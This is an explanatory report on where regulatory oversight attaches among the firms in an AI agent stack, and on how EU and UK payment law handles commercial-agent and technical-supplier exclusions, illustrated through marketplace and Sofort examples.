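# Where regulatory oversight attaches in layered AI agent stacks

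## The firms behind an AI agent and how a regulatory perimeter works

An AI agent is software that takes in information, makes a plan and acts on it, for example by changing a record, sending a message or making a payment. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the four UK regulators that form the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), distinguishes agents from assistants by whether they act. An assistant may search the web and report back, while an agent uses what it finds to finish a multi-step task, often by running other software as tools.

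Several firms are usually involved in an AI agent, and a supervisor can oversee only those that fall within the law's definitions. A definition that covers only firms handling customers' money gives the supervisor no power over the firm that trained the model, while one that covers only the firm that trained the model may place no duties on the firm that offers the agent to the public. The definitions therefore determine which firms need a licence and which must open their records to inspectors.

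### Four layers

The chain of firms and software behind a working agent is an agent stack, and it has four layers. The model developer trains the underlying AI model. It controls the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. The agent platform runs the software around the model. That software turns the model's output into actions, connects it to tools such as a search engine or a payment page, stores a memory of earlier steps and holds the credentials (passwords, access keys, card details) that outside systems ask for. The integrator builds a particular product from a model and a platform: it writes the standing instructions, picks the tools and chooses the points at which the agent must stop and ask. The operator offers the finished agent to customers, or uses it in its own business, so it has the customer relationship and receives the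 complaints. (In the EU's AI Act, "operator" has a wider sense and covers every role in the chain.)

Writers divide the chain into different roles. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish a developer, a deployer, a user and a recipient, who is affected by the AI's action but had no part in producing it. Their deployer is the firm that adapts a model for some purpose, while the AI Act's deployer is whoever uses the system in its work, so the same word can refer to two different firms. *Unpacking the AI Stack*, an article from the software industry group BSA, treats the integrator as a separate role and gives the example of a video-call platform with an AI note-taker built on an existing model.

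Even the boundary between an AI model and the system around it is unsettled. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They found many definitions of an AI system but far fewer of an AI model. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, the model developer supplies the model, and firms in the other three layers work mostly on the system. But an integrator that trains the model further on its own data also changes the parameters, so the boundary no longer cleanly separates its work from the developer's.

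### A ticket from London to Cardiff

Suppose a customer asks the agent in a travel company's app to find the cheapest train from London to Cardiff next Friday morning and pay for it. The travel company is the operator. It bought the agent from a software company, the integrator, which built it on another firm's agent platform. The platform calls a language model that a fourth firm trained.

The platform sends the customer's request to the model together with the integrator's instructions. The model returns a proposed step, such as a timetable search, and the platform runs the search and sends back the results. This loop repeats for the fares, the choice of train, the seller's terms and finally the payment, which uses card details the customer saved earlier and the platform holds. The DRCF calls this the bundling of actions. Steps that a person once decided on separately happen quickly or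 in parallel, and customers may not know when they will next get to decide.

Now suppose that the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong Friday. Each firm holds a piece of the explanation.

| Layer | What it can change | What it sees of the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The weights and the model's general safeguards | The requests that reach its model, if it hosts the model itself; seldom the product behind them |
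| Agent platform | Tools, permissions, spending limits, stored credentials | Each search and each payment attempt; not always the reasons for the product's settings |
| Integrator | Instructions, choice of tools, the points where the customer must confirm | Its own test runs and whatever logs the platform passes on |
| Operator | Whether to offer the agent, what to promise, when to refund | The customer, the booking and the complaint; very little of the model |

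A single firm can occupy several rows. A model developer that sold its own booking agent to the public would fill all four. Several firms can also share a row. Reed and colleagues note that several firms may adapt a model, in sequence or in parallel, before it reaches the business that uses it.

### How firms assemble real agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best public evidence on how actual stacks fit together. It documents 30 prominent agents, chosen from 95 candidates, as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents, and 13 enterprise platforms on which businesses set up agents for their own workflows. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Just under a quarter responded, and only four sent substantive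 comments.

The headline finding is that nearly all of the agents rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Given the detailed results, "most" would be safer than "nearly all", because five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China, and Chinese developers run their own models. Outside China, only the frontier AI companies run proprietary models, and the other developers in the sample buy access to other companies' models. Nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose between model providers, so the model developer behind a product can differ from one customer to the next.

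OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is integrated. OpenAI trains the model, runs the software around it and can see how people use the agent. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, divides the work among three firms. OpenAI supplies all the models, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer's staff fill in templates that set the agent's task and whether its actions need approval. HubSpot and its customer therefore share the integrator's role. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither side fully controls or sees the other's contribution, because the platform cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model.

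Little safety information about AI agents is public, and there is less for those further up the stack. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The missing share was 44% for chat agents, 60% for browser agents and 66% for enterprise platforms. The large AI companies published the most, but much of it concerned their models. Only four agents had a published safety document about the agent itself. Enterprise platforms tended to offer security certificates and optional safeguards, and generally left it to the business customer to tell people that they were dealing with an AI. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators who read only the model's documentation may be falsely reassured, because much of the behaviour that matters for safety comes from the planning, tools and memory around the model.

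An empty entry means only that the company published no safety work, not that it did none. The sample also leans towards large firms and leaves out specialised agents, so the Cardiff booking agent would not have qualified. It therefore probably understates how often an agent and its model come from different firms, since a small specialist has even less reason than a large software company to train its own model.

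### From trigger to supervisor

A regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary around the activities or firms that need authorisation or carry supervised duties. Authorisation is a regulator's permission to carry on a regulated activity, and it brings continuing supervision. UK financial law is a good example of how a perimeter works, because guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, lists the steps in order in *PERG 2 Authorisation and regulated activities*.

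A firm first looks at the trigger, the fact that brings it within the scope of the rules. Here the trigger is carrying on, by way of business, an activity that the legislation lists. Whether a firm acts "by way of business" is a matter of judgement. The factors include continuity, commercial purpose and scale, and no single factor is likely to settle it.

The activity must also take place in the United Kingdom, but the law defines this broadly. If a firm makes all the decisions about a portfolio from a UK office, managing that portfolio counts as a UK activity even if the owner's management, the assets and the trades are all abroad.

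The firm then checks whether it can rely on an exclusion, which is a provision that removes an activity from the perimeter that would otherwise fall inside it, or is exempt for some other reason. If not, it must apply for permission. Once it has permission, it must follow a rulebook and answer to a supervisor.

Firms argue so hard over these definitions because of the penalties. Carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a criminal offence punishable by up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine, although a person who took all reasonable precautions has a defence. Some of the firm's contracts may also be unenforceable.

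Each firm in an agent stack has to go through these steps for itself. An employee needs no separate authorisation because the employee is carrying on the employer's business. The same reasoning can extend to some self-employed agents, but the FCA thinks it unlikely that a company could rely on it. A platform company therefore could not easily defend itself by arguing that its software only carries on the travel company's business. Looking up trains to Cardiff needs no financial licence, but moving the customer's money may need one, and the definitions of the payment activities determine which of the four firms is moving it.

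A law can apply because of a firm's activity, its status, such as being a bank, or its size. It can also apply because of a system's purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the AI Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, a class that depends largely on what the system is for. Legislators can add triggers as markets change. Several cryptoasset activities will enter the UK perimeter from 25 October 2027, and the FCA has told firms that they will need authorisation before carrying them on.

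The perimeter limits the supervisor as well as firms. Reed and colleagues give the example of an investigation into the social network X by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom could examine whether X had dealt with the risk that its users would come across illegal AI-generated images. It could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created such images, because the Act's definition covers only services where one user may encounter what another has generated or shared.

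### What a firm does and what a firm is

In common usage, activity-based regulation means rules triggered by what a firm does, and entity-based regulation means rules triggered by what a firm is, such as its size or status. Borio, Claessens and Tarashev of the Bank for International Settlements offer a stricter test in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), classifying a rule by what it constrains. A technical standard for payments that applies regardless of the provider's other business is activity-based. A bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based because it ties the bank's capital to the riskiness of its assets, and so constrains a combination of activities inside one firm.

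The common usage and the stricter test can lead to different conclusions. A cap on mortgage size relative to the home's value constrains a single activity, but in practice it may bind only banks. Borio and colleagues point out that this leaves room for regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm arranges the same business so that a lighter rule applies.

In *Regulating big techs in finance*, Carstens, Claessens and colleagues observe that financial regulation is mostly activity-based at present. They favour activity-based rules where the activity itself creates the danger and a rule can constrain it regardless of what else the firm does. Entity-based rules suit cases where the danger is that a firm doing many things at once will collapse or be disrupted. They want both kinds of rules for large technology companies that move into finance.

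Borio and colleagues wrote about financial stability, so their argument applies to consumer agents only by analogy, though a useful one. An activity-based rule on starting payments would apply to whichever firm starts the payment for the Cardiff ticket, whatever its size, but not to a model developer that only supplies text. An entity-based rule for the largest model developers would cover the one firm whose model may underlie thousands of products, but would do little about this particular purchase. The dependence on three model families that Staufer and colleagues found is a reason to have both rules, since an outage or a faulty update at one developer could disrupt many operators at once.

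### Supervision before harm, liability after it

Supervision operates mainly before anything goes wrong, through licences, standing duties and inspection. Civil liability operates afterwards, when a court or an ombudsman decides who must compensate whom. For the customer with a ticket for the wrong Friday, liability settles who must refund the fare. A supervisor would ask, months earlier, whether anyone had tested how the agent handles dates and whether it must show the customer the ticket before it pays. Liability does little for losses of this size, because hardly anyone sues over a train fare, even if ten thousand people have lost one.

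Supervisors also fine firms after the event, and they learn much of what they know by studying past failures. Reed and colleagues argue that agents make this method less effective because an agent's choices vary from one run to the next, so a single breach is weak evidence of whether the same service will fail in the same way again. If they are right, supervisors have to do more of their work before launch, and it matters more which firm they can question at that stage.

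### Why the choice of layer matters

A firm can answer for a risk only if it knows about the risk and can do something about it. Reed and colleagues argue that AI supply chains separate knowledge of a risk from control over it. Suppliers withhold what they know for commercial reasons, and may not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks arise only when parts from different firms are combined, and first appear when someone uses the finished system.

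If a regulator ordered the travel company to stop its agent from buying tickets for the wrong day, the company could withdraw the agent or print a warning. It could not retrain the model, and it might have no way to find out whether the model misread "next Friday", the platform supplied the wrong date or the integrator left out a confirmation step. Moving the whole duty to the model developer would not help much either. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only when the model is combined with particular tools in a particular setting. But the right layer depends on the risk, and they add that the model is still the best place to deal with some problems, such as leaks of sensitive training data, because otherwise every product builder would have to create the same safeguard.

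A remedy can leave the original problem in place even when one firm provides every layer. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model, and OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the disclosures changed the service, but the disputed data may have remained embedded in the model.

A serious objection to this argument is that imposing a duty on a firm can give it the control that the duty assumes it has. The FCA requires financial firms that outsource to make sure their suppliers cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises, and technology suppliers responded by offering contract terms for financial customers. Reed and colleagues accept this precedent and would keep the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible, but they expect suppliers to resist making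 promises about behaviour that nobody can predict. A bank might still be able to get those promises, but a small travel company probably would not.

BSA, a software industry group, says that obligations should "fit the company's role". In the same article, it argues for a high threshold before a firm that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. Firms at every layer can describe their roles narrowly, and if they all succeed, a duty may fall on no one. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the AI Act has one such gap, because no firm counts as the provider of the whole chain when an agent links several suppliers' systems through tools that the user chose. Each supplier could then meet all its own obligations without anyone having to check, before launch, that the systems work safely together.

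## The payment-law exclusion for commercial agents and its use by online platforms

Firms described their roles narrowly to avoid supervision long before AI agents existed, and payment law offers a well-documented example. The EU's first Payment Services Directive (2007) required a licence for moving other people's money. It excluded payments through a commercial agent, a legal term unrelated to AI that means someone with authority to negotiate or conclude a sale or purchase for a payer or a payee. Online marketplaces and food-delivery sites soon claimed the exclusion. Lawmakers narrowed it in a second directive in 2015, and a new Payment Services Regulation, due for its final vote on 14 December 2026, would narrow it again.

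### Why a sales agent needs no payments licence

Suppose a carpenter hires an agent to sell her chairs at trade fairs. The agent negotiates a price of €100 with a buyer, takes the money and later gives the carpenter €90. A literal reading of the rules would make this money remittance, a payment service in which a firm receives funds from a payer in order to pass a corresponding amount to the payee. But the agent takes the money as part of selling the chair. A buyer who pays an authorised agent has normally paid the carpenter, and the carpenter chose the agent and can dismiss him. Licensing every such agent as a payments firm would be expensive and protect few people.

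Suppose the carpenter instead lists the chair on an online marketplace. She sets the price, and the marketplace's software records the sale when a buyer clicks. The marketplace takes €100 into its own bank account, waits until the buyer confirms that the chair has arrived, and sends her €90 at the end of the month. With 10,000 such sales a month, it could be holding €900,000 meant for sellers. If it went bankrupt just before paying them, sellers or buyers would lose that money. A payments licence addresses this risk mainly by requiring the firm to safeguard customers' money, either by keeping it in trust accounts at a bank or by covering it with a guarantee or insurance.

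Both the trade-fair agent and the marketplace collect the price of a chair and pass it on, but the agent sells the chair, while the marketplace mostly provides a place for the sale. Lawmakers have had trouble defining this difference.

### The 2007 wording and the Lieferheld ruling

The first Payment Services Directive excluded payments through a commercial agent who acted "on behalf of the payer or the payee". This wording did not expressly rule out an agent who acted for both. *The impact of Payment Services Directive 2 on the commercial agent exception*, an account of the German market by the law firm CMS, explains that platforms liked the exclusion because they could deduct their commission before paying sellers, and buyers did not have to arrange payment with each seller separately.

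In September 2011 the Cologne Regional Court ruled against one of these platforms, the food-delivery site Lieferheld, in a dispute with its rival Pizza.de. Hüllemann (2012) reported in a payment-cards magazine that the court found Lieferheld accepted money to pass it on to the payee, and so was running a remittance business that needed a licence. eBay had planned to start collecting buyers' payments and passing them on to sellers in summer 2012. It postponed the change to 2013 after BaFin, the German financial regulator, signalled that eBay would need a licence too.

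Hüllemann thought that the great majority of intermediary platforms in Germany had no licence. His estimate needs some caution because he ran a company that processed payments for platforms and was, by his account, the only licensed payment institution in Germany independent of the banks. He also wrote that BaFin was holding back and that the real threat to unlicensed platforms was lawsuits from competitors who complied with the law. This description of enforcement fits the Lieferheld case.

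Kovacs, Rieg and Welz explained BaFin's reasoning in *Internet payment methods* (2014). They wrote that negotiating means agreeing on the substance of a deal, particularly the price and the condition of the goods, while concluding means making the declaration that brings the contract into being. A platform that only forwards a buyer's declaration has no authority to conclude a contract. They added that a platform could not change this by stating in its general terms that it represents the seller, because its software only helps buyers and sellers reach agreement automatically.

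Other countries were less strict. In the 2015 directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, lawmakers acknowledged that member states had applied the exclusion very differently.

### "Only the payer or only the payee"

The second directive, known as PSD2, changed the exclusion in two places. The agent now needs authority "via an agreement", and must act "on behalf of only the payer or only the payee". According to Recital 11, lawmakers made these changes because some member states had let e-commerce platforms use the exclusion while acting for both buyers and sellers, with no real margin to negotiate or conclude the sale. Lawmakers thought this exposed consumers to risk and distorted competition. Under the recital, a platform that acts for both sides can stay outside the rules only if it never possesses or controls the customers' money.

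In its impact assessment, the European Commission wanted to go further and deny the exclusion to agents who work for consumers. But under the final wording, someone who buys goods for a consumer and acts for nobody else can still qualify.

A marketplace can try to meet the 2015 wording formally by signing an agency contract with its sellers and none with its buyers. A national supervisor asked about this problem through the European Banking Authority (EBA), which publishes answers on how EU payment law applies. The Commission replied, in the EBA's *The implementation of commercial agent exclusion for B2C e-commerce platforms*, that such a platform could qualify if the seller had authorised it to negotiate or conclude the sale and it did not also act for the buyer. The supervisor would have to judge from the business model whether the platform met these conditions, and the Commission conceded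 that PSD2 gives no criteria for this.

Platforms also pointed to a contract clause under which the buyer's debt to the seller ends as soon as the platform receives the money. If the platform then fails, the seller bears the loss, because the clause does nothing to protect the money itself. In the EBA's *The implementation of commercial agent exclusion for e-commerce platforms*, the Commission replied that this clause does not by itself take a platform outside PSD2. The supervisor who raised the issue had described platforms that kept the money for up to a month, under their absolute control and with no safeguarding.

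Supervisors learned from these answers that one popular clause was not enough, but not what would be enough. BaFin filled the gap with its existing approach. According to *Commercial Agent Exemption*, on the German legal blog PayTechLaw, BaFin expects an agent to have real room to set prices or conditions, at least within limits, and to use it. An agent who only concludes contracts must still have some say in whether a sale goes ahead. FIN LAW, a German law firm, adds that a platform does not qualify for the exclusion if the seller has already fixed the content of the declaration the platform makes in the seller's name.

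PayTechLaw reasonably doubts that this treatment of online platforms is justified, since commercial agents in the offline world often have no room to negotiate either. A box office that sells theatre tickets at the printed price does not negotiate, yet few people would call it a payments firm. BaFin's approach makes most sense as a way of separating agents who take part in selling from firms that mainly handle money, but discretion over the price is only a rough indicator of that difference. Supervisors elsewhere continued to interpret the exclusion more broadly, so the divergence that lawmakers had complained about in 2015 persisted after their amendment.

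### The UK test: can the platform bind anyone?

The UK implemented PSD2 through its Payment Services Regulations 2017, and chapter 15 of the FCA's Perimeter Guidance Manual (PERG 15) explains how they apply. A platform can fall outside the regulations without relying on the commercial agent exclusion. According to the FCA's *PERG 15.5 Negative scope/exclusions*, a platform that buys goods and resells them on its own account may not be providing a payment service, because the buyer's money is meant for the platform itself. This applies only if the buyer has no contract with the original supplier.

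A platform that passes money on is regulated only if it also provides payment services as a regular occupation or business activity. The FCA's *PERG 15 Guidance on the scope of the Payment Services Regulations 2017* interprets this to mean an activity in its own right, not one merely ancillary to other business. Letting agents who handle tenants' rent, solicitors who run client accounts, and crowdfunding platforms that transfer money between participants generally fall outside the regulations for this reason. But a payment service is not ancillary just because it is part of a package. The FCA gives the example of escrow, where a platform holds the buyer's money until the seller has delivered. A platform that regularly does this is likely to need authorisation.

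If the platform is still within the scope of payment regulation after these steps, it can try to rely on the commercial agent exclusion. In the FCA's view, a platform has authority to conclude a sale only if it can bind the buyer or the seller to that sale. Providing the technical means for a buyer to place an order or a seller to accept one is not enough. Online fundraising platforms cannot use the exclusion because they have no authority to negotiate or conclude a sale or purchase for anyone.

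The platform must also act for one side only. The FCA's *Commercial agent exclusion (CAE)* treats it as a sign that the platform acts for both sides if the money goes into an account the platform controls and the buyer's debt ends only when the seller has been paid. So the debt clause that the Commission considered insufficient on its own does have some relevance in the UK.

British and German supervisors could reach opposite conclusions about the same marketplace. Suppose the carpenter accepts terms that let the marketplace take orders in her name, and its software accepts every order at her listed price. Each acceptance binds her, which appears to meet the FCA's test of authority. The arrangement would fail BaFin's test because the software has no discretion. The German test is harder to avoid because a firm would have to change how it does business, not just redraft its terms. It is also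 harder to apply, since nobody has said how much room to negotiate is enough.

### How platforms responded

Many of the larger platforms came under payment regulation. In Vixio's *EU's PSR 'The Last Sweep' For Commercial Agent Exclusion* (2024), an article from a regulatory news service, the lawyer Roderik Vrolijk said that the main parties were already covered and that firms now preferred a proper licence to relying on the exclusion. Hüllemann had described the start-up capital for a licence as very high, while Kovacs and colleagues called it low. The minimum for most payment services is €125,000, and the new EU rules would raise it to €150,000, according to The Fine Print (2026), a legal blog. That sum is a much heavier burden for a website that sells a few hundred chairs a year than for eBay. A licensed firm also needs internal controls and suitable managers, which add to the cost.

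A smaller platform can hand the money to a licensed payment firm. PayTechLaw's *Marketplaces and online platforms under PSD2* explains that the payment firm must then sign a contract with each seller. In 2012, Hüllemann had advertised an easier arrangement, in which the payment firm had a contract only with the platform. Signing up every seller takes longer, but the contract gives each seller a direct claim on a supervised firm.

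The platform can also become the seller by buying goods and reselling them, so that the money it collects is its own. PayTechLaw warns that it must then behave like an ordinary retailer and bear the risk of unsold goods and warranty claims. Some German platforms instead had sellers assign them their claims against buyers, so that the platforms were formally collecting money owed to them. Kovacs and colleagues rejected this approach, arguing that an assignment changes how the platform processes a payment but not the underlying payment service.

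Redrafting the contracts is usually the cheapest option. A platform can declare that it represents only the sellers, give itself the power to accept orders, and add the clause that ends the buyer's debt once the platform receives payment. The money still stays in the same bank account for just as long. If the redraft succeeds and nothing else about the business changes, it is regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense. The other options either bring a supervised firm into the payment or make the platform take on a retailer's risks.

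### Limited networks

A platform that does not qualify as a commercial agent may try to use the limited network exclusion instead. This covers payment instruments, such as cards and apps, that people can use "only in a limited way". A staff canteen card clearly qualifies. PSD2 recognises four types: instruments for use on the issuer's own premises, those for use within a limited network of providers that have direct commercial agreements with the issuer, those for buying a very limited range of goods or services, and certain social or tax vouchers valid in a single country.

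PSD2 sets no numerical limit on the size of a limited network. Its recitals rule out instruments that work in more than one limited network and those designed for a network that keeps growing. The FCA therefore looks for a constraint on growth that doesn't depend on the issuer's wishes. An issuer cannot qualify just by promising to cap the number of shops it admits. Restrictions in the customer terms are generally not enough either, and the card itself should block purchases outside those restrictions where technically possible.

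Under this approach, London's Oyster card can qualify because it pays for travel within a closed transport system, but a "city card" open to every shop in a city generally cannot. A card for one shopping centre may qualify, but only if the issuer has an agreement with each shop. An agreement with the centre's owner is not enough. The FCA considers instruments for online marketplaces unlikely to qualify, given the range of goods and sellers, but an app that pays only for taxi journeys could.

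PayTechLaw suggests that its cookie marketplace might use the exclusion if the marketplace stopped selling cookbooks and created its own payment method, which customers would load with money and use to authorise each purchase. It is unclear whether removing the cookbooks would make a difference, which illustrates how vague the exclusion is.

The limited network exclusion has one safeguard that the commercial agent exclusion lacks. A firm that relies on any of the first three types must notify its supervisor once payments exceed €1 million in twelve months, and the supervisor then assesses whether the exclusion applies. The carpenter's marketplace, with €1 million of sales a month, would pass that threshold early in its second month. If it claimed to be a commercial agent, it would decide for itself whether the exclusion applied, and the supervisor might learn of it only after a complaint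 or the marketplace's collapse.

In 2022 the EBA issued guidelines to make national practice on limited networks more consistent. It told supervisors to consider factors such as the area a network covers and the volume and value of its payments, but two supervisors can still assess the same network differently. According to the law firm YPOG, BaFin has since added a reference to the guidelines in its own guidance.

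### What the new Regulation changes

In June 2023, the Commission proposed the Payment Services Regulation, which borrowed a definition for the commercial agent exclusion from a 1986 directive that protects self-employed sales agents in their dealings with the businesses they represent. The proposal also required the agency agreement to give the agent's client, whether buyer or seller, "a real margin to negotiate" with the agent or to conclude the deal. Sophie Peeters, a consultant quoted by Vixio, thought the changes added to the confusion, partly because the 1986 directive protects agents while payment law protects the people who pay and receive money.

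The proposed condition was also odd because it referred to the freedom of a platform's customers, when the doubt had always been whether the platform itself had any freedom to negotiate. In the text that negotiators settled in 2026, the added condition concerns what the agreement gives the commercial agent, and The Fine Print reads the exclusion as narrower than before. The emphasis seems to have moved to the agent's own role, where BaFin had put it in 2014. Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, say the purpose is to stop platforms and intermediaries from evading the duties of payment firms.

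Lawyers disagreed about how far the proposal reached. Andrea De Matteis told Vixio that even a marketplace that leaves the money to outside payment processors would probably need a licence. In the same article, Vrolijk assumed the opposite: firms would have to get out of the flow of funds or get a licence. Vrolijk's reading is easier to square with how a perimeter works, because a firm needs an exclusion only if it provides a payment service to begin with. (Technology suppliers that never possess the money have a separate exclusion.)

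The proposal changed the limited network exclusion less. The Commission kept the existing types and asked the EBA to specify their conditions in binding technical standards that build on the 2022 guidelines. According to the law firm Freshfields, the agreed package clarified or narrowed several exclusions, most notably the one for commercial agents.

Each member state had to write the two directives into national law, whereas the Regulation will apply directly. This will reduce the differences between countries but not eliminate them, because national supervisors will still decide whether a particular platform qualifies for the exclusion. A new directive, PSD3, will accompany the Regulation and govern how payment firms obtain their licences.

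The Regulation is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025 (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The member states' ambassadors approved the agreed text in April 2026. In May, the chair of Parliament's economic committee said she would recommend accepting the Council's position unamended, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The Council formally adopted that position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that the committee approved the Regulation on 1 December and gives 14 December as the date of the final vote.

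Sources differ slightly on when the Regulation will start to apply. PwC Legal (2026), writing about the April text, expected it to apply 21 months after it enters into force, with a few provisions following later. After the Council's vote, the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that the Regulation's measures would apply in stages, between 18 and 21 months after publication. If the EU publishes the Regulation in January 2027, PSD2 will govern platforms until the summer or autumn of 2028.

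### One chair under three texts

The table uses the sale of the carpenter's chair to show how much depends on the wording. It compares her trade-fair agent with two versions of the marketplace. One version holds the €100 until the buyer confirms delivery. The other has redrafted its terms so that it represents only the carpenter, its software accepts orders in her name, and the buyer's debt ends when the marketplace receives the money.

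| Who takes the €100 | First directive (2007) | Second directive (2015) | New Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-fair agent who haggles for the carpenter | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Marketplace that waits for the buyer's confirmation | No licence in lenient countries; licence in Germany | Licence | Licence |
| Marketplace with redrafted terms | No licence in lenient countries; licence in Germany | Depends on the national supervisor | Probably a licence |

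Under the first directive, a lenient supervisor could accept that a marketplace serving both sides acted for "the payer or the payee". A German supervisor would have treated it like Lieferheld, as a firm that takes money to pass it on.

The marketplace that waits for confirmation does not qualify under the 2015 wording. It holds the money partly to protect the buyer and partly for the carpenter's benefit, so it can hardly claim to act for only one of them. The redrafted version of the marketplace has a better case because it has an agreement with the carpenter and none to represent the buyer, and the Commission accepted that such a platform could qualify. BaFin would still refuse the exclusion, because the software accepts every order at a price the carpenter set.

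The new Regulation would probably bring other supervisors closer to BaFin's position. To keep the exclusion, the marketplace would need a real role in the sale, such as bargaining with buyers over the price of each chair. Few carpenters would want a website to bargain for them, and no website could do it by hand for 10,000 sales a month. The marketplace could realistically get a licence, use a licensed payment firm, or buy the chairs and resell them. Under either of the first two options, a supervised firm would have to safeguard the €900,000.

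## The payment-law exclusion for technology suppliers and the line at payment initiation

A marketplace that hands its payments to a licensed firm no longer holds buyers' money, but it may still run software that the payments depend on. Data centres, card terminal makers and phone wallet companies are in a similar position. EU payment law does not require most of these firms to have a licence, because it excludes technical service providers, which support payment services without possessing the funds. Since 2015 the exclusion has not covered firms that start payments from accounts held with other providers. Lawmakers made this change largely because of Sofort, a German company.

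### What the exclusion covers

The current exclusion is in PSD2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015). It covers technical service providers that support payment services but do not hold the money being paid "at any time". Its examples include data processing and storage, authentication, communication networks, and the supply and maintenance of terminals.

Suppose a customer pays a shop by card. The terminal sends a message to the shop's payment firm, and the money moves between payment firms without passing through the company that supplies the terminal, so that company needs no licence. If it offered to collect the day's takings in its own account and pay the shop each evening, it would lose the exclusion because it would possess the money. Even a few hours' possession would be enough, because the wording sets no minimum period.

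The requirement to *support* a payment service implies that another firm is providing one. That firm normally has a licence, and its supervisor can ask how it chooses and checks its suppliers. The exclusion is easiest to defend under that arrangement, and much harder to defend when the supplier deals directly with the public and the licensed firm knows little about what the supplier does.

PSD2 also bars two services, payment initiation and account information, from ever counting as technical services. In EU law, a payment initiation service initiates a payment order, at the user's request, from an account held with another payment firm. An account information service gives the user consolidated information about one or more payment accounts online, as some budgeting apps do. Neither involves holding money. UK law made the same change in 2017. The FCA's *PERG 15.3 Payment services* lists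 eight payment services, six carried over from the earlier rules and these two new ones.

### How Sofort paid for things without touching the money

Sofort launched in Germany in 2005, when many online shoppers there had no credit card. Suppose a buyer used it to pay the carpenter €100 for a chair. At the checkout, she selected her bank and typed her online-banking login into Sofort's page. Sofort's software logged in to the bank as her, checked that the account could cover the price and filled in a transfer to the carpenter. It then prompted her for the one-time code the bank required for each transfer and entered it. The bank sent the €100 directly to the carpenter's account. Sofort confirmed to the carpenter that the transfer was under way, so the carpenter could ship the chair without waiting a day or two for the money.

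Sofort used the buyer's credentials and started the payment, but it never held her money. Like today's exclusion, the first directive's covered technology suppliers that never possessed the funds, but it had no exception for starting payments. In the recitals to PSD2, lawmakers acknowledged that the first directive had not applied to payment initiation services, which were therefore not necessarily supervised by any authority.

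German banks objected to Sofort on security grounds. Their standard terms told customers never to enter their PIN or one-time codes on another company's website, but Sofort's business depended on customers doing so. Banks argued that customers who got used to this would be more likely to fall for fraudsters' fake payment pages. A bank also could not tell whether the customer or Sofort had logged in, and the login exposed much more than one payment required, including balances and past transactions. If money went missing, it was unclear who should bear the loss.

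The banks had a commercial motive as well. Several owned Giropay, a rival service for paying from a bank account, which sued Sofort's operator. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, concluded in 2016 that the banks' terms broke German and EU competition law. It accepted that banks may protect their customers' credentials, but did not think a consistent security policy required this ban, and the ban kept out a cheaper competitor. The European Commission had opened an inquiry in 2011 into whether the banking industry's standards for online payments shut out other firms. It closed the inquiry in 2013 after the industry body dropped the standards project, and proposed PSD2 a few weeks later.

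An unsupervised company was collecting banking passwords, as the banks said, but the competition authorities were right that the banks should not be the ones to decide whether it could. A licence addressed both problems by making a public authority responsible for checking the company, which removed the banks' best reason for refusing to deal with it.

### A lighter licence

PSD2 requires a firm that only initiates payments to have €50,000 of starting capital, rather than the usual €125,000. Because the firm never holds customers' money, it does not have to safeguard any, but it must carry professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. When a customer reports a payment she did not authorise, her bank refunds her first and then recovers the money from the initiation firm if that firm was at fault. The insurance or guarantee makes it more likely that the firm can pay.

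A firm that only provides account information has even lighter duties. It needs insurance and registration, but no starting capital. The UK makes the same distinction. According to the law firm Harper James, payment initiation firms should apply for authorisation as a payment institution, while account information firms apply to join a register.

In return, banks must give these firms access to customers' payment accounts and cannot require a contract first. The initiation firm must identify itself to the bank each time, keep the customer's credentials safe, leave the amount and payee unchanged, and use the data only to provide the initiation service. These conditions match the banks' objections fairly closely, and they would have been hard to impose on Sofort while payment law did not cover it.

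### Holding the money and starting the payment

Payment law has two main tests for a firm that sits between the payer and the payee. The firm probably needs a licence if it holds the money or if it starts the payment from an account held at another firm.

The possession test covers firms that could lose other people's money, while the initiation test covers firms that could misdirect it. If the carpenter's marketplace went bankrupt, its sellers could lose up to €900,000. An initiation firm that handled the same 10,000 sales a month would hold none of the money, so its bankruptcy would cause buyers and sellers little more than inconvenience. But a fault in its software could send 10,000 payments to the wrong account, and a thief who broke into its systems might be able to do the same deliberately.

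(Account information firms meet neither test. Lawmakers brought them in because they have access to people's accounts, and access alone is enough to do damage.)

The possession test is much easier to apply, since a supervisor can check whose bank account the money went through. Initiation is harder to assign because a person asks for the payment, one firm's software may write the instruction, a second firm's may send it to the bank, and the bank carries it out. PSD2 defines a payment order as an instruction from the payer or payee to its payment firm, but it does not say how much another firm must contribute before that firm has "initiated" one.

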